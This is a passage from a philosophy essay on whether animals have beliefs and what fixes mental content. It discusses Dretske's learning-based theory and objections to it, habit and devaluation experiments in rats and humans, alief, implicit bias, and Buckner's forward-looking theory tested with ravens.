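Ludwig makes a similar point about people. Suppose a man believes a colleague has insulted him. A belief does little without other states, so he may do nothing if he is timid, or hit the colleague or plan the colleague's downfall if he is hot-tempered. Next week the same belief may lead him to do something else. But recruitment, as Dretske describes it, connects a state to one kind of movement. If the state later causes a different movement, how it came to cause the first does not explain why it causes the second.

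The natural reply is that learning recruits a belief for a role in which it produces different behaviour depending on which other states are present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this. The taste of a pellet can strengthen a connection between a visual state and a peck, but it acts only on what is happening in the bird at the time. It is hard to see how it could give a state a role that depends on the contents of many other states, most of which were not involved when the bird learned. Ludwig is probably right about such simple reinforcement, but experiments are needed to determine whether animals have other ways of learning that could produce this role.

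### Content that comes too late

Ludwig also objects that, on Dretske's theory, the bird's visual state acquires its content when learning recruits it, and by then it already causes pecking. So the content cannot have made the state a cause of pecking. The state became a cause because it indicated red pellets during the learning period, before it represented anything.

For Dretske, to say that C represents red pellets is to say that C causes a movement *because* it indicated red pellets. So if the bird's belief explains its pecking, then C causes a movement because of the fact that C causes a movement because it indicated red pellets. Ludwig calls this nonsense. If a bridge fell because of rust, the fact that rust explains the fall is not a further cause of the fall. Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that a state represents whatever it has indicated in the past, but then tree rings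 would have content, and so would almost anything else that has lasted for any length of time.

Dretske replied to an early version of this argument at a conference in 1991. He suggested that content can help to explain behaviour by pointing to the real cause, without being a cause itself. Suppose a colleague explains why Marta takes all the calls from Warsaw by saying that she is the firm's Polish interpreter. Her title points to what got her the job, which was her ability to speak Polish, but played no part in getting it. Ludwig asks why people would then mention content at all, when they could mention what the state used to indicate. One answer is that they seldom know the details, and content summarises them conveniently.

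This reply, however, makes it harder for Dretske to answer Dennett. Dretske insisted on learning because he held that content explains what an individual does only if that individual is a learner. But if content merely points back to a history in which indicating something was useful, then the state inside the gilia can point to such a history too, although most of it happened to the plant's ancestors.

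### Creatures with no past

Another objection to Dretske's theory is that a creature might have beliefs without having learned anything. Ludwig imagines someone who has existed for five minutes. Both he and other people would still explain his behaviour by giving his reasons. If he opened a window, he would say that he wanted some fresh air and thought this would help. On Dretske's theory he would be wrong, because learning has not recruited any of his inner states. A defender of Dretske can reply that the example assumes that such a person could have thoughts. Ludwig thinks the ease with which people imagine him is some evidence that he could.

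The swamp duplicate, which philosophers call Swampman, raises the same problem. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that defenders of history-based theories mostly refuse to be guided by intuition here. They say their account of belief is empirical and can overrule common sense, just as zoology overruled the idea that whales are fish.

They also argue that if a state can be in error only by failing at its function, a thing whose parts have no functions cannot get anything wrong. Suppose a man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing, but nothing has given the organ in the duplicate's chest a function to fail at, and the same would be true of its eyes and brain. The view is consistent, but it is hard to accept that nothing is wrong with the duplicate.

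Lalor agrees that content needs a history, but thinks a few moments may be enough. In his example, a man is about to shoo away a fly when his duplicate appears in a swamp and begins the same movement. If there is no fly in front of the duplicate, the duplicate will soon stop. If there is one, the duplicate will follow the fly with its eyes and keep waving. Lalor argues that by then the states that control the waving are about the fly.

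Dretske could accept part of this, since a duplicate that can learn could start to acquire beliefs with its first meal. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander are stricter, holding that without an evolutionary past the duplicate could at best do something that resembles learning. Even on Dretske's view, though, it would acquire beliefs one by one. In its first week it would find its way to the man's house, greet his wife by name and look in the fridge for his beer, and Dretske would have to say that it did most of this without any relevant beliefs. Yet anyone predicting its behaviour would have to talk as if it had them.

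### From rats to people

Dretske thought that a person's beliefs differ from a rat's proto-beliefs mainly in being far more numerous and forming a much richer network. Lockery and Stich argue that conditioning is a poor model for human belief because human beliefs are so specific. A man may believe there is beer in the fridge without believing there is ale or stout. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. A husband may believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he has no idea how to tell a diamond from a fake. The last example is especially awkward for Dretske because nothing inside the husband seems to indicate diamonds, leaving nothing for learning to recruit.

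Dretske can reply that the difference lies in the richer network of beliefs. Oedipus's belief about Jocasta differs from a belief about his mother because it combines differently with his other beliefs, as became clear when he learned who she was. The husband's belief depends on other beliefs, perhaps about what the jeweller told him. This seems to be the right kind of answer, but it uses the connections between beliefs to explain much of what Dretske had explained by recruitment.

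Lockery and Stich still see some use for Dretske's theory. If one rat presses a lever when a light comes on and its identical twin does not, a complete description of their nerve circuits would leave out what happened to each rat to make them different. They think Dretske has described well how such a history explains the difference, and they leave open whether the explanation needs to mention belief or misrepresentation.

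### Room for error

It is unclear what the state of a simple learner represents. In another of Dretske's examples, a bird eats a few monarch butterflies, finds them foul, and learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but, in the example, taste fine. (Biologists have since found that viceroys can taste bad too, but the example would work with any harmless mimic.) The bird has made a mistake if its state represents monarchs, but not if it represents monarchs or viceroys. Fodor raised much the same difficulty about the frog's signal. Philosophers call it the *disjunction problem*, because it always seems possible to turn an apparent mistake into a correct judgement by adding an "or" to what the state represents.

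Dretske's answer was that a state represents whichever of the things it indicates explains why it was recruited. Lockery and Stich reply that the bird's state would then represent only foul-tasting monarchs, rather than all monarchs or viceroys, since some monarchs contain no poison and the bird learned nothing from those. By the same reasoning, if food follows only some of the flashes of light in a rat's cage, the rat's state represents only those flashes. That seems wrong, because the rat cannot tell the flashes apart and presses the lever at all of them. But if the state represents everything that sets it off, it can never be false.

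Stich adds a case in which the conditions the rat's state might represent always occur together during training. A single switch turns on the light in the rat's cage and connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state then indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed the switch, that pressing the lever will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. Millikan suggests asking what the rest of the animal needed from the signal. That would favour food over the switch, but it is less clear that it would settle whether the state represents the light.

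Another proposal, from Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), is that the learning period fixes the content and only later misfires count as errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two objections that Fodor raised in 1984. First, there is often no clear point at which learning ends. Second, if a child learns to recognise dogs and later takes a fox for a dog, a fox on the last day of her training would have had the same effect on her, so one could equally say that she had learned to recognise dogs or foxes. A theory that is supposed to explain where content comes from cannot rely on her teacher's intention that she learn about dogs.

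The difficulty is how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose that the visual state occurs a hundred times while the bird is learning, 95 times in front of a red pellet and 5 times in front of a red bead. The probability of a pellet, given the state, is 0.95, and the probability of a pellet or a bead is 1. If indication requires a probability of 1, the state indicated only that a pellet or a bead was present, and a bird that later pecks at another bead has made no mistake. The state could have represented pellets if there had been no beads during learning, but then the bird could be wrong only about things that its training left out.

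If a probability of 0.9 is enough, the state can represent pellets, and the bird was wrong about the five beads. But "pellet or bead" also meets that threshold, and if three of the pellets were stale, so does "something that tastes good", at 0.92. The correlations do not determine which of these the state represents. *Building Belief* describes a similar case, in which birds of one species live across a region where viceroys are common at one end and absent at the other. Somewhere in the middle, where viceroys are very rare, a bird avoids one. There seems to be no fact about whether the bird mistook it for a monarch or correctly judged it to be "a monarch or a viceroy".

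Several philosophers have concluded that Dretske's appeal to learning fails. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning does not make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that correlation and function together are not enough for representation, although the failure suggests how a better theory might go. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner thinks that any theory that explains content only by a creature's past will face this tension, and he looks instead at how the creature would correct its mistakes.

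## Habits and other learned states that fall short of belief

An animal needs very little machinery to learn from its errors. In 1972 the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for conditioning, in which an animal comes to expect one event after another, such as a shock after a tone. Each signal has an *associative strength*, V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when that signal occurs. In a simplified form of the rule, each trial changes V by

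ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

Suppose that a tone always comes before a shock and that the learning rate is 0.3. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, and V rises by 0.21 to 0.51. On the third it is 0.49, and V rises by 0.147 to 0.657. Each step is smaller than the last because the shock is less of a surprise. If the shocks then stop, the error on the next trial is −0.657, and V falls to about 0.46. (The temporal-difference rule, a later extension, applies the same idea to predictions that change from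 moment to moment.)

The rule explains a result called *blocking*, which the psychologist Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Kamin gave some rats 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, and then 8 trials in which a noise and a light together came before the shock. Other rats had only the 8 trials with both. He then turned on the light alone while the rats were pressing a lever for food, since frightened rats press less. On his scale, 0 meant that a rat stopped pressing while the light was on, and 0.5 meant that the light made no difference. The rats trained only with the noise and light together scored 0.05, and the rats first trained with the noise alone scored 0.45.

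Both groups of rats had seen the light come before a shock eight times, but only one group had learned to fear it. At a learning rate of 0.3, the noise's association with shock has a strength of about 0.997 after 16 trials. This leaves almost no prediction error when the light first appears, so the light gains only about 0.001 on that trial. For the other rats, the error is 1 and the light gains 0.3.

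Blocking looks like sensible reasoning. A woman who knows that strawberries give her a rash has no reason to suspect the cream she ate with them. But the rule needs only one number for each signal and some simple arithmetic. An animal that follows it is corrected by experience, and if something inside the animal varies with the prediction error, the animal also registers its errors. (Whether such a signal could itself be a metarepresentation is a further question.)

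On most accounts, a rat that has learned to freeze at a tone does not thereby have a belief, because it need not be able to infer anything from what it has learned. Dretske's theory requires less for belief, but even he might have called the rat's state only a proto-belief.

### Rats that no longer want the food

In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, developed a test of whether a rat that presses a lever has learned anything about what pressing produces. Hungry rats first learned to press for sugar pellets. Later, away from the lever, the experimenters let them eat the pellets and then made them ill with lithium chloride injections, until they no longer wanted the pellets. A comparison group received the same pellets and injections at separate times, so it still wanted the pellets. The experimenters then returned the rats to the lever and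 counted presses without delivering any food.

Leaving out the food in the last stage is essential. If pellets had still come, the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something nasty. They had never been punished for pressing, yet the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are nasty.

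Adams then varied the amount of training in experiments published in 1982. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the illness pressed less afterwards, but rats that had made 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such an animal would refuse the pellet if someone offered it.

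Psychologists call the moderately trained rat's lever press *goal-directed* and the overtrained rat's a *habit*. On the usual explanation, a goal-directed press depends on a representation of the outcome and on how much the rat values it. In a habit, the sight of the lever or the box triggers the press directly. Food strengthened this connection during training, but the connection doesn't represent the food, so changing the food's value doesn't affect it.

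The overtrained rat therefore need not have any false belief. It may still represent, correctly, that pressing the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are foul. It is more like a man who keeps dropping teabags where the bin used to be, although he knows he has moved it.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out a weakness in the test. It identifies a habit by finding no difference between two groups, but it could also find none because the rats are confused or the groups are too small. Experiments on the brain provide more direct evidence. Rats behave as if by habit when researchers disable the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, and their habits become goal-directed again when researchers disable the outer part. Watson and colleagues conclude that there are two systems, but they think the two often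 work together and that behaviour lies on a continuum.

Some apparent habits have another explanation. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that rats made less hungry pressed a lever less only if they had already eaten the food pellets when not hungry, as though they had to learn that the pellets were less good then. After longer training this experience made no difference, which looks like habit. But a second experiment traced the effect to how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not how much they had pressed. Even overtrained rats pressed less after more experience of the pellets when not hungry. These rats may have been slow to change a well-established estimate of how good the pellets were.

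Repetition does not always produce a habit. Bouton reports that rats left to press a lever freely can form one after about 360 rewarded presses. In another experiment, pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, and only about half the tones brought any. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, those rats still pressed less if the food had made them ill, so pressing had not become a habit. When every tone brought food, habits formed. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when its result is certain. Unexpected food or a move to a different box can make a habitual press goal-directed again, so habit learning seems to suppress what the rat knows about the outcome without erasing it.

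### The difficulty of producing habits in people

People obviously have habits, but psychologists have found it hard to produce them through long training, which works in rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of a mild shock to the left or right wrist. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and showed the signals again. On average, pressing fell by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. Students who had the longer training were not significantly more likely to go on pressing when there was no need.

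In another attempt, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who trained for one day had pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days about 11,400. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, and the extra training made no detectable difference.

This attempt followed the design of a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, which found that longer training made people less sensitive to the change in the snack's value. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists three later studies that failed to repeat the result. In two of them, most people in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack, and the researchers inferred that a single day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected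 that many of these people were still acting on a goal. For example, they might have planned to eat the snack later, or they might not have been full.

To test this, they used money instead of food, so that one outcome came to mean a loss. Among 107 people, the length of training again made no difference, and most responded sensibly to the change. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. So an action that looks like a habit may come from a belief and a desire that the experimenter has overlooked.

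In the other standard test of habit, experimenters reverse the effect of an action, so that pressing prevents a reward instead of producing it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, conclude that this test does not reveal habits in people either.

One explanation is that people form habits but can override them if they have time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes experiments in which people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set for longer were more biased towards it when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this effect had largely gone when they answered after two and a half to three seconds. Similarly, someone who has changed her password is most likely to type the old one when she is in a hurry. The number of times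 a person has done something is therefore a poor guide to whether she is now doing it because of what she believes.

### Grammar and inference

On the usual explanation, a habit does not represent its outcome. Other states seem to have content, but many philosophers hesitate to call them beliefs.

English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus". Suppose some state in a woman's brain represents the rule that words for size come before words for colour. She learned it as a child, it guides what she says, and it could have been wrong. But she has never thought about the rule and could not state it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich called such states *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. He thought they differ from beliefs because people normally have no conscious access to them and because they are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning.

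Suppose the woman's old teacher told her that English adjectives can go in any order. She believes that if size words have to come before colour words, her teacher was wrong. If she also believed that size words have to come first, she would conclude at once that her teacher was wrong. But she does not draw this conclusion from the state that guides her speech, even though that state has the content the inference needs. To work out the rule, she would have to try out a few phrases and notice which sounded odd, as if she were studying somebody else.

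The state is only partly isolated, since it contributes to her judgement that "a red big bus" sounds odd, and she can reason from that judgement. But it affects her reasoning only in this way, whereas a belief about word order could affect how she taught a foreign friend, marked an essay or settled a bet.

### The glass walkway

The Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that juts out over a side canyon of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Visitors pay to walk on it, which they would hardly do if they thought it might break, yet many are frightened and some cannot make themselves step onto the glass. The American philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler used this example in *Alief and Belief* (2008) to introduce what she called *alief*, an automatic cluster of a representation, a feeling and an urge to act. On the walkway, the sight of the drop comes with fear and an urge to get off.

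The visitor's fear does not respond to what she knows. She may read about the strength of the glass, watch a hundred people cross, and even recognise that her fear is misplaced, and still tremble. So even in a creature that can recognise its errors, some of the states that guide its behaviour persist after it recognises that they are misplaced.

In *Against Alief* (2013), Mandelbaum objected that Gendler faces a dilemma. If an alief has the content that the walkway is dangerous, it is hard to distinguish from a belief that conflicts with the visitor's other beliefs. If it is only an association between heights and fear, it seems too simple to explain everything Gendler wanted it to explain. This is a good reason to doubt that alief is a single new kind of state, but a less convincing reason to say that the visitor believes the walkway is dangerous. She does not warn her children to stay off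 it, expect to read about an accident, or wonder why the authorities have left it open.

*Implicit bias* is harder to classify. Suppose a manager says, sincerely, that women make equally good engineers, but tends to rate an application slightly lower if it has a woman's name on it. Psychologists often look for such biases with the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. If the manager is faster when one key stands for both "men" and "engineering" than when it stands for both "women" and "engineering", the test counts this as a bias. (One person's score can vary a good deal from one sitting to the next, so a single result says little about an individual.)

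Gendler treated such biases as aliefs, but Mandelbaum has argued that they are beliefs because they take part in inference. He cites a 2005 experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, in which people learned that someone they disliked disliked a third person. On an indirect measure, they then tended to favour the third person. If they had only been associating the two people with each other, they should have liked the third person less.

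Other philosophers think the evidence is more mixed. Alex Madva argues that implicit attitudes often fail to respond to the logical structure of what people learn, and so are probably not beliefs. Neil Levy calls them "patchy endorsements", because people use them in some inferences but not in others that would be just as easy. Levy's description fits the experiments best. It suggests that the manager is one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, with some dispositions of a person who thinks women make worse engineers and many of a person who does not.

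### Evidence and stubborn beliefs

Habits, rules of grammar and aliefs fall short of belief in different ways. These differences suggest three marks of belief other than the ability to recognise one's own error. A belief responds to evidence, it can be used in many inferences, and the actions it leads to depend on what the person wants.

Responding to evidence means more than responding to a stimulus. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly. If one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we can explain the movement without mentioning what the chameleon thinks. But another animal might go after rabbits in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, which may have nothing in common except that they are all evidence of a rabbit. Bennett argues that describing what this animal thinks and wants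 identifies a pattern that a list of its mechanisms would leave out.

An animal could use evidence in this way without ever learning from its failures. Bennett imagines a creature with a huge range of inborn responses to different clues, which never drops a response that has stopped working. He doubts that any such animal exists, but thinks that if one did, its goals could still explain its behaviour. In earlier work, though, he had treated the ability to learn as part of what separates belief from merely taking in information.

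People can also hold beliefs that hardly change in the face of evidence. In the Capgras delusion, a man may be convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, and remain convinced even when she shows him her passport and tells him things that only his wife could know. If beliefs had to change when the evidence went against them, he would not believe that she was an impostor. Some philosophers accept that he doesn't, but he says sincerely that she is one, and he may also be hostile to her and refuse to eat what she cooks. A prejudiced landlord is an even clearer case. He thinks that students never pay their rent, and treats every student who pays on time as an exception. He plainly believes it, since he asks students for larger deposits and expects trouble at the end of each month.

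Carolina Flores has argued that people with delusions keep the capacity to respond to evidence, even if something prevents them from using it fully. The man who says that the passport must be a forgery is responding to evidence, though badly, and so is the landlord who invents exceptions. The visitor on the walkway can stay afraid without explaining away the engineers' report. So it is plausible that belief requires some capacity to respond to evidence, but actually giving way to good evidence is only typical of beliefs. Responding to evidence is also not sufficient for belief. A rat's fear of a noise grows and fades with the evidence that a shock is coming, and so does an associative strength in a computer simulation of the rat.

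### Inference and compartments

If a belief must be available to many inferences, the woman's rule of grammar is not a belief, but no one's beliefs are all available to one another. The American philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Lewis had not noticed because he used different beliefs on different occasions and never all three together.

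It would be odd to deny that Lewis believed these things, since each could guide his reasoning about some journeys. So a belief need not be available to every relevant inference. It does seem to need to be available to a variety of them, though there is probably no exact number that is enough. The Capgras delusion is a borderline case here too. Many people who have it never look for the missing husband or wife, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that they fully believe what they say.

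Being available for inference is not enough to make a state a belief either. A detective may suppose, for the sake of argument, that the butler is guilty, and work out how he could have got the key and why the dog was quiet. She can draw as many conclusions from this supposition as she could from a belief, but she will not arrest him if she only supposes he is guilty.

The moderately trained rat combines two things it has learned, and this is at least the beginning of inference. The devaluation test does not show how many other inferences the rat could draw. It might be able to use what it knows about the lever only to decide whether to press it.

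### Changing desires

The test directly examines whether an action changes when the animal's desires change. The moderately trained rat passes and the overtrained rat fails. Even the rat that passes may not adjust at once. Dickinson and colleagues found that rats that were no longer hungry pressed the lever less only after they had eaten the pellets while not hungry. People usually need less experience of this kind to adjust. Someone who has just had a large lunch can pass up a bun without first having eaten one when full.

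A person can hold a belief that is not currently combining with any desire. A woman with severe depression may want almost nothing and still believe that the chemist's shuts at six. If she came to want something from the chemist's, the belief would affect when she left the house. This suggests that belief requires only a readiness to combine with desires. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes a more extreme example, the Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and have no disposition to act at all, but form beliefs about the weather and hope for sun. If such creatures are possible, belief does not require even a readiness to act. But their beliefs still combine with their desires to produce feelings, because a Weather Watcher that hopes for sun is disappointed when it expects rain. A readiness to combine with desires to produce actions or feelings may therefore be necessary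 for belief in any creature that has desires.

It is harder to say whether this mark is sufficient. A satnav stores the information that a bridge is closed, but that information may no longer matter if the driver changes the destination. The satnav can also use it to plan different routes and estimate arrival times, and will drop it after receiving a traffic report that the bridge has reopened. The satnav has all three marks to some degree, yet many people would hesitate to say that it believes anything.

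Staddon, in *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, thinks little depends on the answer. People say a chess program is trying to control the centre of the board, but someone who understands the program in detail will rarely find anything in it that corresponds to trying or believing. Staddon considers such words makeshift explanations and thinks it is better to look for the mechanisms. That is reasonable advice for someone who already knows where to look, but researchers found two mechanisms behind the rat's pressing partly because they asked whether the rat was acting on what it knew about the food.

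Anyone who attributes beliefs to a goal-directed rat but not to a satnav needs a further condition to distinguish them. One possible condition is that the believer must have goals of its own. The satnav has none, because the driver chooses the destination and nothing matters to the satnav. Another is conscious experience, as Schwitzgebel suspects. Davidson's condition would exclude the satnav too, because the satnav does not understand that what it has stored about the bridge could be false. But it would also exclude the rat, unless rats understand that they can be wrong.

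## The ability to correct a mistake as what fixes content

A frog's snap at prey depends on a signal from its eyes. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Some fibres fired strongly when a small dark object moved into view, but hardly responded when the lights dimmed or the whole scene shifted. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober credit Lettvin's team with pioneering this research. A frog can starve among dead flies because they do not move. The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert later found that toads are a little more selective. A dark strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, sets off hunting, but the same strip moving upright usually does not.

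A pellet has everything these fibres respond to, so it is hard to say whether the frog's signal represents a fly, prey in general or only a small dark moving speck. The signal might also represent the pattern of light that a fly casts on the frog's retina, rather than the fly itself, because that pattern sets off the signal. The *distality problem*, as Roche and Sober call it, is to decide which cause in this chain the signal represents.

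Roche and Sober show that having only states that are never false can be a poor strategy for an animal. Suppose that ten things pass a frog, of which four are flies, two are pellets and four are neither. The frog gains 1 from eating a fly and loses 2 from eating a pellet. If it puts flies and pellets in one category and eats everything in it, it is never wrong about the category, but it gains 4 from the flies and loses 4 from the pellets, for a total of zero. Another frog tries to tell flies from pellets and gets one in ten of them wrong. On average it eats 3.6 flies and 0.2 pellets, for a total of 3.2, so it does much better despite its mistakes. In making this comparison, however, we assume that we already know what each frog's states represent.

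### Macbeth and the frog

Jerry Fodor suggested in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990) that what matters is whether a creature can recover from its mistakes. He wrote that frogs "are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", bee-bees being airgun pellets. Fodor himself sometimes swatted at something that only looked like a fly, and Macbeth starts at a dagger that is not there. Fodor thought that the frog, unlike himself and Macbeth, was in no position to recover from its mistake.

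Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, observe that Fodor did not take this idea much further. He left unclear what recovery involves. Macbeth reaches for the dagger, cannot grasp it, and concludes that there is no dagger, so he recognises his error. An animal might also recover by ceasing to make a certain mistake, without thinking about its earlier judgement. Buckner builds a theory of content on this less demanding kind of recovery.

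### Content as the direction of revision

Dretske looked for a state's content in the learning that had produced it, but had trouble finding content that was definite and could also be false. Buckner looks instead at future learning. Suppose a state currently responds to a cluster of features in a certain environment. On Buckner's view, its content is the property it would probably come to track better in that environment if the creature's error-correcting learning were working properly and changed the state at all. The change need never happen, because the content depends on how the state would be likely to change.

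The bird in the earlier example met a few red beads among the red pellets while it was learning. To decide whether its state represents "pellets" or "pellets or beads", Buckner would ask what the bird would do if it kept meeting beads. If it would come to notice that beads are shinier and stop pecking at them, its state already represents pellets, and it was wrong about the first few beads. If it would keep pecking at beads whatever happened, it was not wrong about them. If it would also learn to leave stale pellets alone, the content is probably closer to "fresh pellet". This test also avoids one of Fodor's objections to Dretske, because it doesn't require saying when the bird's training ended.

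This means an experiment could settle a dispute about content. The experimenter shows an animal that it has made a mistake and sees whether its responses change and in what direction.

Buckner supposes, following Karen Neander, that frogs do not change their responses however often they swallow pellets. If so, learning would not make their signal track flies more closely, and the signal does not represent flies in the sense his theory describes. This may oversimplify real frogs and toads. Once a bumblebee has stung a toad, the toad usually refuses to eat another. But a pellet does not sting, so the frog may get no sign that it has made a mistake. On Buckner's theory, what an animal can represent depends partly on which of its mistakes have consequences it can detect.

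### A network that checks its own predictions

Buckner needs a mechanism that could correct a creature's representations without first needing information about what they represent. His example is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's 1993 model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a *predictive autoencoder*, a network of simple units arranged in layers. The input layer receives information that other parts of the brain have already processed. The output layer predicts what that information will be a moment later, and a smaller hidden layer connects the two. The network compares its prediction with what arrives and adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely.

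Suppose that such a network responds to a plastic decoy on a pond as it would to a duck. On a scale from 0 to 1, it predicts quacking at 0.9, floating at 0.9 and feathers at 0.8. The correct values are 0, 1 and 0, because the decoy floats but does not quack and has no feathers. The sum of the squared differences, a common measure of error, is 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 1.46. For a real duck it would be only 0.06. The network might reduce errors of this kind by giving more weight to quacking and less to a ducklike outline. To do this, it needs only to compare predicted and actual features, without being told that the decoy is not a duck.

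Over time the network tends to find groups of features that reliably occur together, as feathers, quacking and webbed feet do because there are ducks. Buckner describes this as a search for stable low points in a landscape whose height is prediction error. Learning moves a representation downhill, and once it is on the side of a valley it will probably reach the bottom. Its content is the property at the bottom of the valley, even while it is still on the slope.

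Two pressures determine how the representations change. The first, *predictive differentiation*, makes the representations of cases more distinct when those cases lead to different outcomes. The philosopher and psychologist William James found that claret and Burgundy tasted almost identical at first, but with practice he learned to notice slight differences between them. According to Buckner, he learned to notice these differences because they helped him predict what was on the label.

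The other pressure, *redundancy compression*, merges cases that lead to the same outcomes. The network's hidden layer is too small to represent every pattern separately, so the network treats patterns alike when telling them apart would not improve its predictions. James thought that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, people would probably not distinguish coldness from wetness. Merging can also be quick. When Oedipus learns who Jocasta is, he merges his representations of his wife and his mother, and what he associated with either now applies to both. Buckner suggests that surprise speeds up such changes by releasing acetylcholine, which briefly makes connections in the hippocampus and cortex easier to alter.

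Buckner distinguishes four tiers of content, each of which can build on those below it, and the forward-looking theory covers only the third. Tier 1 content comes from natural selection and guides fairly inflexible behaviour, such as the frog's snap. Tier 2 content comes from simple conditioning of the sort that Dretske described. At Tier 3, a creature revises its representations in response to its own prediction errors. Tier 4 requires language and social life, through which people can discuss their mistakes and pass on what they learn. The features that the network predicts, such as quacking, already have content from the lower tiers.

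### The big kitty

When Buckner took his three-year-old daughter to the zoo, she saw a tiger and said, "Look at the big kitty!" As with the child who takes a fox for a dog, a theory on which content depends only on her past may imply that she made no mistake. But she knew a good deal about domestic cats, and the natural explanation is that she thought the tiger looked like one.

On Buckner's theory, the child's representation means *cat* because she will very probably learn to exclude tigers. She has not yet reached a stable grouping. Adults are often in the same position, as they may discover when they first see an ocelot. Buckner accepts that some cases could be less clear. For example, a younger child's representation might be midway between cats and tigers and later split in two. Whether this is true at age three but not at five is a question for research.

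A girl who grew up among people with a single word for cats, tigers and lions might never narrow her representation. Her "big kitty" would then be correct, even if her brain were identical to that of Buckner's daughter on the day of the visit. This result is strange, but many philosophers already accept that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings.

### Ravens at the peephole

Buckner's main evidence comes from a long dispute about whether any animals understand that others can see. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. Some of the food was in the open and some was behind a barrier, where only the low-ranking chimpanzee could see it. Low-ranking chimpanzees were more likely to take the food their rival could not see. Some researchers concluded that they represented what the rival saw. Sceptics replied that they might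 represent only the rival's *line of gaze*, an imaginary line from its eyes to the nearest solid object.

For years every experiment seemed to fit both the view that animals represent seeing and the view that they represent only lines of gaze. Buckner's theory suggests a way to test between them. An animal that represents seeing should be able to learn new signs that another animal can see, whereas one that represents only lines of gaze has no cue to use when no eyes are in view.

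Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried this with ten hand-reared ravens in Austria. Ravens steal from each other's food stores, and they hide food more quickly if another raven is watching. Each bird received cheese and dog food in one of two rooms separated by a wall with two windows. In the observed condition, the window covers were open and the bird could see another raven in the other room. In the non-observed condition, the covers were closed, but the bird could still hear the other raven.

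The experimenters then introduced the ravens to a two-centimetre-wide peephole in one of the covers. A person in the other room showed the raven a piece of cheese through the hole, buried it in the sand while the raven watched, and opened the door so that the raven could find it. One raven was scared of the peepholes and took no further part. The other nine learned to find the cheese within two or three sessions. They had now looked through a peephole, but had never hidden food with one open.

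For the test, the covers were closed and one peephole was open. There was no raven next door, only a hidden loudspeaker that played a raven's calls and wingbeats. The ravens finished hiding their food more quickly than in the non-observed condition (p = 0.012) and went back less often to improve their hiding places (p = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from when another raven was watching. With nine birds, that is only weak evidence that they behaved the same way in both conditions, and the difference in hiding time was fairly close to significant (p = 0.08).

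The ravens did not take account of everything, since they showed no significant preference for hiding food out of the peephole's view (on average, they made 2.8 stores out of view and 1.8 within it). The design also has a gap, because the birds heard live ravens when the peepholes were closed and recordings when one was open, and no condition combined recordings with closed peepholes. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that if the recordings had sounded odd, the ravens should have been cautious in general, yet they still hid food and went back to look at it.

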